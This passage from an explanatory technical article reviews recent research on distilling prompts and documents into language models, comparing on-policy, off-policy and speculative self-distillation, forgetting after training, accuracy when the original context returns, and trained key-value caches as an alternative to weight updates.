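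Frozen Lake and Sokoban are small puzzle games described in text. Each test had 128 games, and on-policy distillation beat off-policy distillation by four games in one test and three in the other. For mathematics and the games, the researchers also reported the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy, which inflates the trained models' scores relative to the prompted ones. The on-policy lead on medical questions is more convincing.

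Both kinds of distillation beat the prompt they were meant to replace. The researchers attribute this to the extra problems the student practised on during distillation. The test problems were new but of the same kind, so a student can learn a strategy and apply it to similar problems. The results don't show whether it could draw new conclusions from facts in the context.

The teacher's weights normally stayed fixed. When they were updated along with the student's, accuracy on Sokoban dropped from 53.9% to 18.8%. A larger teacher helped smaller students learn from its lessons, even though putting the same lessons in the smaller models' prompts could make them perform worse.

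### A worked answer as the context

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a different context for each question. The teacher is given the question, an expert's answer, and an instruction to respond in its own way. The student is given only the question and generates the text used for training. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, so they change slowly. The method's theory uses the reverse divergence, but the forward divergence worked best in practice.

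The method depends on the teacher being both accurate and similar to the original model. On a task that requires choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5 7B succeeded 42% of the time on its own and 100% as the teacher, with the expert's answer in its prompt. The perfect score is unsurprising because the prompt contained the solution, but the researchers also read 50 of the teacher's explanations and judged the reasoning valid in all of them. The teacher diverged from the original model by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the experts' answers.

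Shenfeld and colleagues tested the method on chemistry, tool use and medical reasoning, and on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025. They report higher accuracy and less forgetting than with ordinary fine-tuning. When one model learned three skills in turn, distillation preserved the earlier skills, while with ordinary fine-tuning the model got worse at each skill once it started learning the next.

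The questions about disasters, such as which regions an earthquake affected, mostly check whether the model absorbed the facts. The skill tests are better evidence of generalization, because the student has to solve new problems without an expert's answer to any of them.

### Letting the teacher write a few tokens

On-policy training can waste much of its computation. Once the student has written a vague or mistaken opening, the teacher often predicts much the same continuation, leaving little to learn from. Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* that, in the chemistry task, the average divergence between teacher and student was 3.3 times as high in the first quarter of a student's answer as in the last.

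Their method lets the student write by default, but the teacher writes the next token wherever the two disagree strongly. They measure disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages each distribution's divergence from the midpoint $M$ between them:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D(P\Vert M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(Q\Vert M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q).$$

For the observatory example, $M$ is (0.7, 0.3) and the result is about 0.10 nats. The teacher would write the next token if the threshold were 0.05, but not if it were 0.2. A threshold near zero gives off-policy training, and one above $\ln 2$, the largest possible result, gives on-policy training. The loss covers every position, whichever model wrote the token. In one experiment, the teacher wrote up to 43% of the tokens early in training but 1% to 5% by the end.

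The method needed 38% to 69% fewer answer tokens than on-policy training on three tasks. Its accuracy ranged from 1.35 points lower to 0.15 points higher. On chemistry, it reached the on-policy method's best accuracy in about 130 minutes instead of 414. This speed required modified software that ran the teacher and student at the same time on separate processors. A simpler implementation would have to wait for the teacher at each token, so it would save less time.

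### What the student forgets

Talaei and colleagues also measured what Qwen2.5 7B lost when it learned chemistry. The last column is the average over six general benchmarks, including the one for instruction following:

| Training | Chemistry | Following instructions | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 72.9% | 66.0% |
| Off-policy, sampled tokens only | 65.0% | 47.0% | 59.3% |
| Off-policy, full probabilities | 65.3% | 48.4% | 59.3% |
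| On-policy | 71.0% | 49.5% | 61.5% |
| Mostly student's text, some teacher's tokens | 73.5% | 66.8% | 64.6% |

Matching the teacher's full probabilities gave almost the same results here as training on its sampled tokens. Who wrote the text mattered much more.

On-policy training reduced the average loss in benchmark scores from 6.6 points to 4.5. But it damaged instruction following almost as much as off-policy training did, and that benchmark accounts for 3.9 of the 4.5 points. The mixed method largely avoided this damage. These results come from one model and one task. The researchers chose them because a newer model, Qwen3 4B, showed little forgetting under any of the methods.

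Ye and colleagues found smaller differences. Before training, their model scored 67.3% on the same instruction-following benchmark. After training on Frozen Lake with the best set of lessons, it scored 65.4% with off-policy distillation and 66.7% with on-policy distillation.

### When the original prompt returns

If a model has fully absorbed a context, supplying that context again should make no difference. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Context Returns*, using 14 combinations of model and task after on-policy distillation. In eight of them, supplying the original context again lowered accuracy and often turned correct answers into wrong ones.

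For example, Llama 3.2 3B originally answered 60.0% of medical questions correctly without the system prompt and 73.2% with it. After distillation, it scored 74.8% without the prompt but 65.3% with it. Of the questions the distilled model answered correctly without the prompt, it got 15.7% wrong when the prompt was added.

This can happen because the loss includes the student's probabilities given $x$ alone, but not its probabilities given $c$ and $x$ together. Training changes the weights that both predictions share, but corrects only the prediction from $x$ alone. The reversal curse has a similar cause.

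The share of overturned answers exaggerates the problem in some cases. In mathematics, the smaller student was about equally accurate with and without the context, yet the reported share was 15.9%. The researchers sampled its answers at random, so some correct answers would probably have become wrong on a second attempt even without the context. Random sampling did not affect the medical results, because the model always chose its most likely token.

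Wang and colleagues propose adding a second loss that keeps the student's answers with the context close to its answers without it:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[D\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid c, x)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The added term treats the answer without the context as fixed, so it changes only the answer given with it. In the medical example, accuracy with the prompt rose from 65.3% to 75.3%, and the share of overturned answers fell to 1.6%. That share fell in 12 of the 14 combinations, though each result comes from a single training run.

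The added loss can hurt performance when the student has learned only part of what the context offers. In one version of Frozen Lake, the student won 73.4% of games without the context and 86.5% with it. Training it to ignore the context lowered its win rate with the context to 70.1%.

### A trained cache in place of new weights

A model can also keep a compressed form of the context without changing its weights. Instead of storing the keys and values for every token of a document, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, train a much smaller set to stand in for them. If $Z$ is this trained cache and $\theta_0$ the original weights, the distillation loss becomes

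$$L(Z) = \mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[D\bigl(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid c, x)\,\Vert\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid Z, x)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

This can save a lot of memory. In Llama 3 8B, the keys and values for one token are 65,536 numbers, which take up 131 kilobytes at 16 bits each. A document of 100,000 tokens therefore needs about 13 gigabytes, while a cache with 2,000 positions would need about 0.26 gigabytes.

Removing the cache restores the original model exactly, so learning one document can't make the model forget another. But someone has to train a cache for each document, and the system has to store and load it before the model can use it. Distillation into the weights keeps the information always available, but the changes are much harder to undo.

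A cache might also support some inferences better than changed weights. Like an ordinary prompt, a cache has entries in every layer, so the second fact in a two-hop question would still be available in the later layers. But compression could remove details that an inference needs, so the advantage is uncertain until the two methods are compared on the same documents.

One of the prompts in *Cartridges* instructs a model to write training questions that combine a fact in the document with one outside it. For example, the document might name a company's chief executive, and the question would be who the executive's spouse is. The cache is therefore trained on two-hop questions that start from the document. A stronger test of whether the cache transfers inferences would use a type of question left out of training, such as reversals.
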